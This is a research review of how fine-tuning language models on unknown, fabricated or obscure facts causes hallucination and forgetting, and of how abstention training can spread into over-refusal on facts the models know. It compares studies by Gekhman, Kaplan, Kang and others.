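The 6.7-point loss is a net figure, so it doesn't show which questions the model refused. For every 100 questions, the model may have abstained on ten that it would otherwise have got right and gained about three elsewhere. Unknown facts made up 33% of the test set, and the model abstained on 41.3% of it. Even if it refused every unknown question, at least 8 of its 41 abstentions per 100 questions were on facts it had produced at least once during grading. Those may all have been weakly known facts, which the model seldom gets right anyway, and in that case abstaining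 on them lost few correct answers.

Gekhman and colleagues point out that accuracy on the answered questions stayed at 61.8% through all 50 epochs, without the decline seen with true answers. Training on fabricated entities should mostly avoid that decline too, as long as the model already knows the answers in the rest of the mix, because a target of "I don't know" contains no new fact to learn, whether the question is about a real village or an invented one. The drawback of longer training was that the model abstained on another 3.1 questions per 100 without becoming more accurate on the rest, so the extra abstentions removed right and wrong answers in about the same proportion as before.

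Gekhman and colleagues also drew the same share of unknown facts from each relation, so the form of a question didn't predict its label. A set of fabricated questions can easily lack this safeguard. The model had no knowledge of 54% of the facts about where people were educated but only 5% of those about which country something is in, so without the safeguard it could have learned to refuse every question about education. The names were also real, and nothing about the word "Benedict" reveals that the model can't locate it. The abstentions are therefore better evidence that a model can learn to abstain based on its own knowledge than results from invented names would be, though they don't show that a model would learn this from invented names.

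### The case against fake facts

The researchers considered using fabricated facts early on, which would have made it unnecessary to sample those 15 million answers. They rejected the idea for reasons they explain in an appendix.

Researchers can fabricate a fact by inventing both the subject and the answer. Gekhman and colleagues object that this covers only a small part of what a model doesn't know, because the model has usually heard of the subject and lacks one particular fact about it. Their example is a model that knows of Barack Obama but not where he was born. Researchers can also attach a false answer to a real subject, for instance by giving Obama's birthplace as London. But if the model already knows he was born in Honolulu, the experiment would measure the effects of contradicting its knowledge instead of adding to it.

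Abstention training on invented subjects avoids the problem with false answers, because "I don't know" doesn't contradict anything the model has learned about those subjects.

The objection to invented subjects also applies to abstention training, where it matters more than in the original experiment. Gekhman and colleagues needed only some facts that the model lacked, but abstention data has to teach the model to distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't. A model that had learned only to abstain on unfamiliar names would not have learned to abstain on the Obama question, because the name is familiar. Training on unknown facts about real subjects would cover this case, but it would again require probing each model to find out which facts it lacks.

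It is less certain how much invented subjects leave out. The researchers claim that the subject is usually familiar but give no count, and how often that is true surely depends on what people ask. EntityQuestions includes many people as obscure as Scott McGrew, and a model may have learned nothing about some of them.

Probing takes a lot of compute, but its labels are no worse than PhantomBench's. In the single-grade experiments, the fine-tuned models answered at most 3.2% of the "unknown" test questions correctly, so few of those facts can have been misgraded. PhantomBench has a comparable error rate of 4.6%.

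### Invented people, some of them known

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, took the approach that Gekhman and colleagues had avoided and invented 3,000 people, with names such as Darreus Hsiao. Each had a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on reworded biographies of 2,000 of these people to make them known, and held back the other 1,000 as unknown. The known and unknown people therefore differed only in whether the model had been trained on their biographies.

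The researchers fine-tuned a baseline model on questions about all four attributes of 1,000 known people. In each variant, they replaced the questions about one attribute with questions about unknown people. They tested the models on the other 1,000 known people. When the birth-year questions were about unknown people, accuracy on birth years fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. The same change for universities cut accuracy on them from 44.2% to 17.9%, and the remaining two attributes also lost about half their accuracy. Attributes still trained on known people lost about 3% of their accuracy on average. On real questions from EntityQuestions, accuracy fell from 19.9% to an average of 16.4%.

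A version of the experiment with real facts showed the same pattern. The average relative loss was 37% on the affected kind of question, 3% on the other kinds used in training, and 7% on a broader set. This partly addresses the concern that fake facts have different effects from real ones, although the loss on the affected kind was smaller than with invented people.

Both studies find that more unknown facts cause more hallucination and that the damage spreads to other questions. Dang and colleagues add that the distribution of the unknown facts matters more than their overall share. They replaced between 5% and 100% of the facts about one attribute with unknown ones. When they kept the remaining known facts about that attribute, accuracy declined gradually until unknown facts dominated, then fell steeply. When they removed those known facts, leaving only unknown ones about the attribute,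 accuracy collapsed even at low replacement rates, although the model saw no more unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues could not have noticed this in their mixed sets because they spread the unknown facts evenly over the relations.

The targets in these experiments were facts, so the result doesn't transfer directly to abstention. It does suggest including a few answerable questions of every kind in the training set, which would take little effort. If the training set contains questions about the locations of invented festivals but none about real ones, the model only sees that kind of question paired with abstention, and it may well abstain when asked about real festivals too.

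To test how the damage spreads, Dang and colleagues also wrote 12 tasks that require some reasoning about a person, such as whether a birth year is odd, along with versions that changed the wording, the meaning or both. After training on unknown people in the original task, performance on that task fell by 25.6%. It fell by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning (is the birth year even?), and by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning but very different wording. Similar wording therefore spread the damage more than similar meaning. This may help explain the losses on Gekhman and colleagues' unseen relations, since "Where is X located?" and "Who founded X?" concern different facts but have a similar structure.

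Training on unknown people reduced the model's attention to the person's name, so the name had less weight in computing the answer. Penalising changes in attention during training reduced the hallucinations, as did finishing the training with some known facts. When known facts made up the last 20% of the data, accuracy returned almost to the level of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same data helped much less. Accuracy also largely recovered on attributes missing from those final facts. This quick recovery, without retraining on the facts themselves, suggests that the model still had many of them but had stopped retrieving them properly.

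Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) report a conflicting result about attention in *How do language models learn facts?* They trained small models from scratch on invented biographies, then fine-tuned them on biographies of new people. Attention stayed remarkably stable while knowledge of the original people collapsed, and a toy network without attention behaved in much the same way. Their models had 44 million parameters outside the embeddings and had seen only biographies, so the two results may each be right for the models tested.

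### How far early stopping protects

If unknown facts do harm only once the model has learned them, a developer could stop training before that happens. Gekhman and colleagues recommend this, but note that it is harder when a model trains on many tasks with different best stopping points. Later experiments suggest that stopping early is less reliable than it first seemed.

In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, the models' old knowledge collapsed within the first few hundred training steps, when they had learned almost nothing about the new people. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the models recover later but did not prevent the initial drop. In experiments by Dang and colleagues, one epoch cut accuracy on the affected attribute by 52%, about as much as 20 epochs did. Larger models were no more resistant to this loss. After one epoch, Qwen3-8B lost 81% of its accuracy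 on that attribute and Qwen2.5-32B lost 74%.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, trained five Llama models for one epoch on real facts about locations. After training on 1,920 facts it did not know, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 83.5% of questions about the facts it knew best, compared with 93.2% after training on the same number of best-known facts. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 72.1% and 89.8%.

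These results conflict with the earlier ones less than the epoch counts suggest. Ye and colleagues updated the weights after every 8 examples, so their single epoch contained 240 updates. Gekhman and colleagues used batches of 128 and needed five epochs to make the same number of updates. Even at its best stopping point, Gekhman and colleagues' model was a little less accurate on highly known facts when all its training facts were unknown (95.6% against 98.7%). A low epoch count is therefore a poor guide to safety, and a developer would do better to track accuracy on known facts throughout training.

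Leaving out unknown facts doesn't entirely remove the risk. Ye and colleagues got their best results with just 240 training examples, and accuracy tended to fall with larger sets regardless of the facts' grade. When Li and colleagues trained only on maybe-known facts, 9% of Qwen2-7B's highly known facts fell to the bottom two grades, though only 1% of Llama 3 8B's did. None fell that far when they retested Qwen2-7B without training it.

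### Losing the ability to abstain

Most of these experiments used models that answered every question from the start, so they can't show how the training affects a model that already abstains. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) studied a model that does, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and tested it on 21,036 questions about real subjects.

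Before the training, the model declined to answer 3,189 of the questions (15%), saying, for example, that it could not find any information. After training on one unknown fact it declined 758, and after ten it declined none. The model trained on ten facts answered "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times, and could no longer correctly answer 409 of the 2,732 questions it had previously always got right.

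The abstentions more likely disappeared because every target was an answer than because the facts were unknown, since training on one unknown fact and ten highly known ones also reduced them to zero. The training also ran for ten epochs at a learning rate 100 times the one Gekhman and colleagues used, and fewer epochs or a lower learning rate might have preserved more abstentions. Still, if eleven examples can remove abstentions that the model's original developers trained into it, abstention learned from fabricated entities could disappear just as easily when someone later fine-tunes the model only on answers.

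## How learning fabricated place names damages knowledge of real places

When a model learns new facts, it gets worse at recalling ones it already knew, especially for questions of the same kind. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Guy Kaplan and colleagues examined whether the names in the new facts matter too. They taught a model that fabricated places lie in real countries, then tested it on real places. The model learned these locations as true rather than learning to abstain. But the researchers made the fabricated names by splicing real ones, much as a developer might to teach abstention, so the damage to the model's knowledge of real places may indicate where abstention would spread.

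### Name-like places and random identifiers

The researchers used Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, and every question had the form "Which country is X located in?" They cut real place names into tokens and recombined them, turning Bergamo and Pasadena into "Bergadena", for example. They discarded any result that matched a real place in their data. For comparison, they also generated random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They then assigned each fabricated place a real country at random and trained the model on between a thousand and a million of these facts.

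The model learned the country of every fabricated place, whether the place had a name-like label or a random identifier. The test questions were about real places that the model had located correctly under every prompt before training. After the model learned a million places with name-like labels, its accuracy on these questions was 39 percentage points below its peak. With random identifiers, the loss was between 0 and 4 points, however many facts the model learned.

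The kind of country name used in the answers had little effect on the damage. The researchers repeated the million-fact experiment, replacing the real countries with spliced country names or random labels. Training on fabricated places with name-like names lowered scores on real places by 38 to 41 points regardless of the type of country name, while training on places labelled with identifiers lowered them by about 4.

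To test whether the degree of resemblance matters, the researchers made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like place with pieces of random identifiers. They trained on 10,000 facts of each kind.

| Name of fabricated place | Similarity to real cities | Score on "is this a city?" | Loss on real places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 points |
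| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The similarity column gives the average cosine between the model's internal representations of the fabricated names and of real cities, where 1 means that two representations point the same way. The next column gives a simple classifier's estimate, based on the representations, of the probability that a name is a city. Real cities score 0.91. The classifier's ordering is less reliable than the cosine ordering because it held in only one of two smaller repeat runs, while the cosine ordering held in both. The researchers took both measurements before any fine-tuning, so a developer could probably estimate in advance which of several sets of names would do the most harm.

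### Habit, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations. One is that the model learns a habit of answering whether or not it knows the answer. That habit alone should do the same damage whatever the fabricated places are called. But training on identifiers did little damage, even though it required just as many unsupported answers as training on name-like places.

Limited capacity, which would make new facts displace old ones as the model fills up, does not seem to explain the damage. The model stored a million facts about identifiers and lost at most 4 points on real places, so it evidently had enough capacity.

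The researchers favour interference as the explanation for this damage. When training changes the weights to produce a new answer for one name, it also changes the response to names that the model represents similarly. The researchers tracked how far the representations of real places moved during training. In every condition, they shifted by about 5% in the first epoch, as the model learned the question format. The shift stayed at about 5% when the fabricated places were identifiers but grew to about 11% when they had realistic names.

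The evidence for interference is strong, but it doesn't rule out every version of the habit explanation. The model could learn to guess only on random identifiers, because they are so easy to tell from place names. A habit of guessing that spreads to real names in proportion to their resemblance to the fabricated ones would also produce the ordering seen in the graded test. The experiments provide clearer evidence that damage increases with resemblance than of why it does.

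Gekhman and colleagues had favoured the habit explanation because the harm spread to kinds of question that were absent from training. Interference could explain both why the harm spread to those questions and why it was smaller there, but Kaplan and colleagues did not test this, because their experiments with fabricated places used only one kind of question. The two papers' results are compatible, and Gekhman co-authored both.

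The two explanations also cover partly different errors. Kaplan and colleagues measured only the loss of facts that the model knew beforehand. A habit of guessing could increase made-up answers to questions the model could never answer, and their measure would not count those answers.

### Milan and Bergadena

Kaplan and colleagues explain why overlap matters by treating the model's factual knowledge as an associative memory, an approach they take from *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024). The memory pairs each subject, represented by a vector called a key, with an answer, which has its own vector. To answer a question, the memory compares the subject's key with every stored key and raises each stored answer's score according to how closely its key matches. It then returns the answer with the highest total. Because Milan's key resembles those of other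 cities, a question about Milan also slightly raises the scores of their answers.

Fine-tuning adds to the same memory. Suppose the model takes one training step on a new subject *j* with target answer *a*. For a real subject *h*, the score of any answer *y* then changes by

Δs<sub>y</sub>(h) = η · [u<sub>y</sub> · (u<sub>a</sub> − ū)] · (k<sub>j</sub> · k<sub>h</sub>)

Here η is the learning rate, the u's are answer vectors, and the k's are keys. ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current probability for each answer. The term in square brackets measures how strongly the step favours answer *y*, and is largest for the target. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects.

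Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan. If both keys have length 1 and their overlap is 0.7, a step that adds one point to Greece for Bergadena adds 0.7 points to Greece for Milan. Suppose Italy leads Greece by 3 points for Milan. Five such steps add 3.5 points to Greece, which is enough to flip the answer even if Italy's score doesn't fall. With an overlap of 0.1, the same five steps would add only half a point.

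With many new places in randomly chosen countries, the pushes partly cancel, because one favours Greece and the next Peru. What remains grows like a random walk. Using some further approximations, the researchers estimate the probability of forgetting as

Pr(forget *h*) ≈ g( m<sub>h</sub> / (η √(S<sub>h</sub>/d)) )

where g is a decreasing function, m<sub>h</sub> is the lead of the correct answer before fine-tuning, d is the number of dimensions of the keys, and S<sub>h</sub> is the sum of the squared overlaps between *h* and every new subject. Forgetting becomes more likely as the new facts grow in number or in overlap, and less likely when the correct answer has a large lead.

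The prediction about the lead matters for rare entities because a model often recalls facts about them under some prompts but not others. In the experiment with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown real facts, accuracy on these half-known facts fell 21 points, from about 64% to 43%, while accuracy on the facts the model recalled most reliably fell about 13 points. Two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, lost 18 to 19 points on half-known facts and 11 to 12 on the most reliably recalled ones.

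The formula correctly ranks the damage within each experiment, but not across experiments if the measured similarities are used as the overlaps. S<sub>h</sub> would be at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000, for a million identifiers, and at most 10,000 for 10,000 name-like places. The identifiers should therefore have done far more damage, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places. The overlap that causes forgetting must be narrower than overall similarity, perhaps because much of that similarity is common to all names. The derivation also assumes that keys stay fixed during fine-tuning, but the researchers saw the representations of real places move. They describe the model as qualitative, and it is best used to predict which facts are most at risk.

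### Replacing "Greece" with "I don't know"

The same formula suggests what might happen in abstention training, but Kaplan and colleagues did not test this inference, since none of their experiments trained a model to abstain.

If the target for Bergadena is "I don't know", each training step raises the score of "I don't know" for Bergadena and, in proportion to the overlap, for Milan. Treating the answer vectors as unrelated and of length 1, the total push on a real subject *h* from one step on each fabricated name is roughly

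Δs<sub>IDK</sub>(h) ≈ η Σ<sub>j</sub> (1 − p<sub>j</sub>)(k<sub>j</sub> · k<sub>h</sub>)

where p<sub>j</sub> is the probability that the model already abstains on fabricated name *j*. Now all the pushes favour the same response. As long as the overlaps are positive, nothing cancels, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of names instead of its square root. The model would become more likely to abstain on real names that resemble the fabricated ones, starting with those whose correct answers have only a small lead. It would lose correct answers to over-refusal, where the original experiment lost them to wrong countries.

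Two things limit this push. First, the factor (1 − p<sub>j</sub>) shrinks as the model learns to abstain, so the push fades once the model reliably abstains on fabricated names, possibly after few examples. Second, if the training set also contains questions about real places with their answers, those examples lower the score of "I don't know" for real names. Whether the model can then fit both kinds of example depends on how differently it represents real and fabricated names.

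The formula for the probability of forgetting does not apply here, because its derivation assumes that every new fact has a different answer. Country targets already violate this assumption, and a single shared target violates it as much as possible. The formula also assumes a single-token answer, while "I don't know" has several tokens. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies a comparable similarity-weighted formula to safety refusals, considers only the first token, on the grounds that it largely determines whether the model refuses. The same simplification seems reasonable for a short, fixed abstention.

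The kind of answer made almost no difference in the million-fact experiment, but each version used many different answers, so it didn't test what happens when all new examples share one. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) used an associative-memory model with the same overlap rule to study the effect of concentrating the new answers. They also trained small transformers on two groups of fabricated people whose attributes came from separate pools of possible answers, then fine-tuned them on new people. When the new answers came from both pools, recall of both groups declined slowly. When they came from only one, recall of the group that used the other pool collapsed early and then partly returned, although the fine-tuning data included none of those people.

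The model still held the old facts during the collapse, but training had hidden them by moving all their representations in a common direction that favoured the new answers. Subtracting this shift from the model's output scores removed the collapse. The shift partly reversed once the model had to learn which new answer belonged to which person.

Palit and colleagues found the same pattern in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, when they taught it arbitrary facts about invented people. When they taught it the manufacturers of real products, the model did not recover by itself. They suggest that a product's type hints at its manufacturer, so the common shift kept helping the model and training never removed it. Removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of the lost facts.

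"I don't know" is an extreme case of concentrated answers. A shift towards it across all questions would be enough to satisfy every fabricated example, so training on those examples alone would not reverse it. This is also an inference. If abstention does spread this way, the facts behind the refused questions probably remain in the model, and further training could make them available again.

### Why abstention may not behave like a fact

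The analogy between learning to answer "Greece" and learning to answer "I don't know" has a serious weakness. To learn the countries of a million fabricated places, a model must store a million separate associations, because nothing about the name Bergadena reveals that it belongs in Greece. Abstention is the same response for every fabricated place, so a model could learn it as a rule, such as "abstain when the name is unfamiliar", without storing anything about Bergadena in particular. If so, the model would store few new associations that could interfere with old ones.

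Some evidence supports this. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) used 64 pairs of questions about fictional and real entities to find a single internal direction that makes a model abstain more or less often. This direction partly overlaps with the directions for other kinds of abstention. A rule would also fit Gekhman and colleagues' finding that training on "I don't know" targets avoided the decline in accuracy caused by training on true answers.

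A rule still has to separate Bergadena from Milan. Qwen's "is this a city?" scores average 0.71 for fabricated names and 0.91 for real ones, which shows that it represents the two somewhat differently, so a suitable rule is available for well-known cities. An obscure real town, however, might well score closer to Bergadena. The rule would then cause over-refusal on much the same names as interference would, those of real places that the model represents like fabricated ones. Interference might become more harmful as the developer adds more fabricated names, but a rule needn't.

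The closest existing test comes from research on unlearning, which tries to stop models from revealing particular information. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) chose 20 real people about whom Llama 3 8B Instruct could answer questions well, and trained it to respond to questions about them with phrases such as "I don't know." At the same time, they trained it on answers about 20 other people, and then tested it on 20 more. A combined score for answers about this last group fell from 0.61 to 0.00. The score is a harmonic mean, so one component near zero could produce this result, but the researchers attribute the fall to excessive refusal. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 51% to 25%, while scores on school mathematics and a broad multiple-choice exam hardly changed.

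The number of refused subjects also mattered. Yuan and colleagues took a model that had already learned about 200 fictitious authors and trained it to abstain on some and keep answering about the rest. The combined score, which here also covered real authors and general facts, was 0.67 when they targeted 1% of the data and 0.00 when they targeted 5%.

These results show that "I don't know" can spread widely even when the training set includes similar questions with answers. But the risk is probably smaller with fabricated entities. The model knew both the people it had to refuse questions about and those it had to keep answering about, so it couldn't separate them by whether it knew them. With fabricated entities, a model could learn to say "I don't know" only about entities it doesn't know.

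Yuan and colleagues greatly reduced the spread by adding a loss for the people the model should still answer questions about. This loss raises the probability of the answer relative to that of a refusal, whereas ordinary training only raises the probability of the answer. With it, the score for other real people recovered to 0.53, but the TriviaQA score recovered only to 34%, so protecting questions about people did not fully protect general knowledge.

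### Limiting the damage

Kaplan and colleagues tested two ways to protect known facts. *Stick to What You Know* presents both methods as alternatives to filtering unknown facts out of the training data.

Self-distillation uses an earlier copy of the model as a reference. The researchers first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a frozen copy. They then trained it on known and unknown facts together, penalizing it when its next-token probabilities moved away from the copy's. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, this reduced the drop in performance on known facts from about 15 points to 2. The model still learned 93.4% of the unknown facts, compared with 94.6% under standard fine-tuning.

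Penalising changes to the weights helped much less than self-distillation. Of the five methods compared with standard fine-tuning, self-distillation had the highest final accuracy on held-out known facts (90.8%), followed by LoRA (83.4%). A possible explanation, based on the associative-memory model, is that interference changes the scores of competing answers, which self-distillation restrains directly. A limit on weight changes does not account for which stored facts overlap with the new ones.

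The other remedy is to update only some of the weights. A transformer's attention layers move information between tokens, while its feed-forward layers appear to hold much of its factual knowledge. Every row of the table except the last shows accuracy after training on known and unknown facts.

| Weights updated | Unknown training facts | Known training facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
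| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, trained on known facts only | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Updating only the attention layers protected old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. This was less effective in the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which still forgot facts unless the researchers trained only one type of attention weight matrix. Self-distillation worked better in these models, keeping them at about 95% on held-out known facts, compared with 85% to 86% after standard fine-tuning.

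Both remedies also worked on more ordinary training data. The researchers fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. An AI judge preferred the model's responses to reference responses 50.5% of the time after standard fine-tuning, 52.3% after self-distillation and 47.2% after attention-only training, so attention-only training may have reduced response quality. The factual test had only 229 questions, but the gap between standard fine-tuning and either remedy was at least 13 questions.

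Attention-only training looks promising for abstention, because the developer wants the model to learn a response without learning new facts. It would also help show whether the model learns abstention as a general rule. If a model trained this way abstains on fabricated names it has never seen, it probably did not need to store an entry for each name in the training set.

Self-distillation would need more care because the frozen copy hasn't learned to abstain, so the penalty would pull the model back towards guessing on questions about fabricated things. A developer could apply the penalty only to questions about real things, where the copy's answers are worth preserving.

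Neither remedy addresses a loss that occurred when the training set contained no unknown facts. The researchers trained the small model only on the facts it knew best, and its accuracy on weakly known facts, which had been about 15% to 17%, fell to 4% or 5%. When the training set included unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 14%. The researchers suggest that practice on easy facts may make harder ones less accessible. A developer who pairs fabricated names only with famous facts could therefore make a model worse at recalling obscure ones, even if the fabricated names do no harm.

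## How refusals learned on unfamiliar subjects spread to familiar ones

A model that learns abstention as a general rule, rather than memorizing each fabricated name, will also apply the rule to some real questions. The affected questions depend on what feature the model learns the fabricated examples share, and unfamiliarity is the obvious candidate. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that the response a model learns for unfamiliar questions becomes its default for other unfamiliar questions, which is what developers who train on fabricated entities hope for. But *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* reports that refusals learned from errors that mostly concern obscure people also spread to questions the model had been answering correctly.

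### The blind guess

When a pretrained model already knows something about a subject, fine-tuning can build on those associations to produce the target answer. An unfamiliar question offers nothing to build on, so the model learns its answer slowly, as Gekhman and colleagues also found. But it can still reduce its training loss by learning what kind of response unfamiliar questions usually get. Kang and colleagues call the best such response an intelligent "blind guess":

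P<sub>unf</sub> = argmin<sub>P</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> L(P, s<sub>i</sub>)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, s<sub>i</sub> is the target for example *i*, L is the loss, and P is a single distribution of responses used for every example. In supervised fine-tuning, the best P matches how often each response appears among the unfamiliar targets. If all of those targets are "I don't know", the blind guess is also "I don't know".

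Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, first with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the correct option a probability below about 70%. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the letters A to D. In another, half were B and half were C. Both fine-tuned models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model drifted towards an even spread over the four letters and the second towards B and C, even when the right answer was A or D.

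In one experiment on TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions, researchers sampled 12 answers to each question from the pretrained model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. A model trained only on true answers gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A model trained to say "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions abstained more instead. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" targets, but they were assigned regardless of familiarity, and its tendency to abstain did not vary with familiarity. Where a model abstains therefore depends on whether the abstention targets go with unfamiliar questions, not on how many targets there are. Training a model to abstain on fabricated entities meets this condition, because questions about them are always unfamiliar.

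Reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises the model's own responses, had the same effect. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When abstaining also lost 3 points, guessing never scored lower than abstaining, and the models guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right averaged 5*p* − 3 points, so abstaining was better whenever *p* was below 0.6. Models trained with that reward abstained more often as questions became less familiar.

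This account predicts that abstention learned from fabricated entities will carry over to unfamiliar real ones, but the prediction depends on what else is in the training set. Suppose a developer adds 1,000 fabricated questions with "I don't know" targets to ordinary instruction data that contains 1,000 real questions the model can't answer. If the model can't distinguish the two groups, its blind guess is to abstain half the time. If it can, it reduces its loss further by making a separate blind guess for each group, abstaining on invented names and making up answers about rare real ones. Kang and colleagues did not test such a mixture, but this possibility follows from their formula and would produce the pattern that Fan and colleagues observed with invented and obscure artworks.

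The account also covers only subjects that are entirely unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that many real questions are partly familiar and leave this "middle ground" unresolved. Their training data still labeled some of these questions as unfamiliar, because a TriviaQA question counted as unfamiliar even if the model got it right in 5 of 12 attempts. Fabricated entities are all entirely unfamiliar, so a training set that contrasts them with well-known facts doesn't teach the model how unfamiliar a subject must be before it should abstain.

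### Two kinds of error

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* provides evidence about where a model draws that line. The researchers asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to complete sentences such as "The name of the father of [person] is" with facts from Wikidata about real people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates.

The researchers divided the wrong answers by how much each depended on the person's name. To measure this, they blocked the model's attention to the name and recorded how much its probabilities for the next word shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the answer as an association error. They classed the rest as unconnected errors, which the model would have been about as likely to make for any other person.

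The paper illustrates the difference with birthplaces. A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston might say she was born in Portland, which is an unconnected error. If it says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is relying on a strong association between him and the city, which helps with other questions about him but gives the wrong answer here. The cut-off between the two kinds of error is somewhat arbitrary. It is an average over correct answers, so some of them also fall below it, and the name may still have some influence on an unconnected error.

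Of Llama's 12,293 answers, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were association errors and 7,381 were unconnected errors. The mix varied greatly with the person's popularity, measured by monthly Wikipedia page views:

| People asked about | Correct | Association errors | Unconnected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most popular group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Association errors therefore mostly concern well-known people. The researchers warn that these errors may make up much of the hallucination users encounter, since users often ask about popular subjects. Even in the most popular group, though, unconnected errors were more than twice as common as association errors.

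### Refusals that reach correct answers

To see how refusals spread, the researchers trained the model for one epoch on 2,000 questions. Half were questions that had produced unconnected errors, now paired with refusals based on ten templates. The model had answered the other half correctly, and those answers served as the targets. The researchers then tested the model on 200 new questions from each category.

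Llama refused 82% of the questions that had produced unconnected errors, so refusals spread well to new cases of the same kind. It also refused 28% of those that had produced association errors (56 of 200) and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly (59 of 200), rates too close to tell apart. Where an answer depended strongly on the person's name, a refusal therefore did not indicate whether that answer would have been wrong. The model had learned to separate, imprecisely, questions on which it had little information from all the others.

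Training on association errors worked much worse. After training on 1,000 of them instead of unconnected errors, Llama refused only 33% of new questions that had produced association errors and 23.5% of those that had produced unconnected errors. The researchers attribute this to recalling a false association looking much the same inside the model as recalling a fact, which leaves training no consistent feature to attach a refusal to. Mistral showed a similar pattern.

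The loss of correct answers is worrying because half of the training questions already had answers as targets, and these covered the same four kinds of fact as the refusals. Dang and colleagues' results suggest that including such questions helps, but this obvious safeguard was not enough to prevent the loss.

Refusals may spread to subjects a model knows well through its internal signals of whether a subject is familiar. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found that artificially adjusting such a signal made a chat model refuse to answer about a famous basketball player. If refusal training makes a model more likely to refuse when this signal is weak, the model could withhold facts it still has.

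### The trade in numbers

Combining the refusal rates with the popularity figures gives an estimate of how the training affects 100 questions about each group of people. In the most popular group, 52 answers were correct before training. Refusing 29.5% of those loses about 15 correct answers, while refusing 28% of the 14 association errors and 82% of the 34 unconnected errors avoids about 32 wrong ones.

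| Per 100 questions | Most popular, before | Most popular, after | Least popular, before | Least popular, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 52 | 36.7 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Association errors | 14 | 10.1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Unconnected errors | 34 | 6.1 | 94 | 16.9 |
| Refusals | 0 | 47.1 | 0 | 78.8 |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 52% | 69% | 5% | 17% |

For popular people, accuracy on answered questions rises from 52% to about 69%, but a third of the refusals replace correct answers. The training is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a correct answer does good, which is probably true of medical questions but may not be true of a pub quiz. The remaining errors are also harder to catch, because association errors, the ones that most resemble correct answers inside the model, grow from 29% to 62% of all wrong answers.

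The trade-off is much better for obscure people, where refusals prevent 77 errors and lose 1.5 correct answers. Even so, five out of six of the answers the model still gives are wrong, so a user who assumes the model knows the answer whenever it gives one will usually be misled.

These estimates assume that each refusal rate is the same at every level of popularity, but the experiment measured only overall rates for its test samples. If the model refuses less often when a subject is more familiar, its refusal rates for popular people are probably lower in every category. Suppose those rates were 15% for correct answers, 15% for association errors and 60% for unconnected errors. The training would then lose about 8 correct answers and avoid about 22 wrong ones, and 63% of the remaining answers would be correct. The estimates also assume that training does not change the answers the model still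 gives, although fine-tuning can make a model forget facts.

### From obscure people to invented ones

This evidence applies closely to training on fabricated entities. An invented person is the extreme case of an obscure one, since the model has no associations with the person, and any biography it makes up would presumably consist of unconnected errors. Half of the training set is refusals about subjects the model knows little about and half is facts it already knows, much like a set that a developer would build with fabricated names.

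But the people in the experiment are real, so the spelling of their names doesn't show which questions the model should refuse, as with the real places used by Gekhman and colleagues. A model that recognised fabricated names by their spelling would refuse fewer questions it can answer, but it would also abstain less often when asked about real people it knows nothing about.

The refusals also included some questions about well-known people, because a third of the answers in the most popular group were unconnected errors. Those examples taught the model to refuse some questions about subjects that appeared often in its training data, which may account for part of the 29.5%. Fabricated data contains no such examples, so a model trained on it should be less inclined to refuse questions about famous people, including questions it can't answer.

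Because of both differences, training on fabricated names would probably cause less over-refusal on famous subjects, and less abstention on real questions that the model can't answer, than the training in the Llama experiment did. It is hard to estimate how much less without a direct test.

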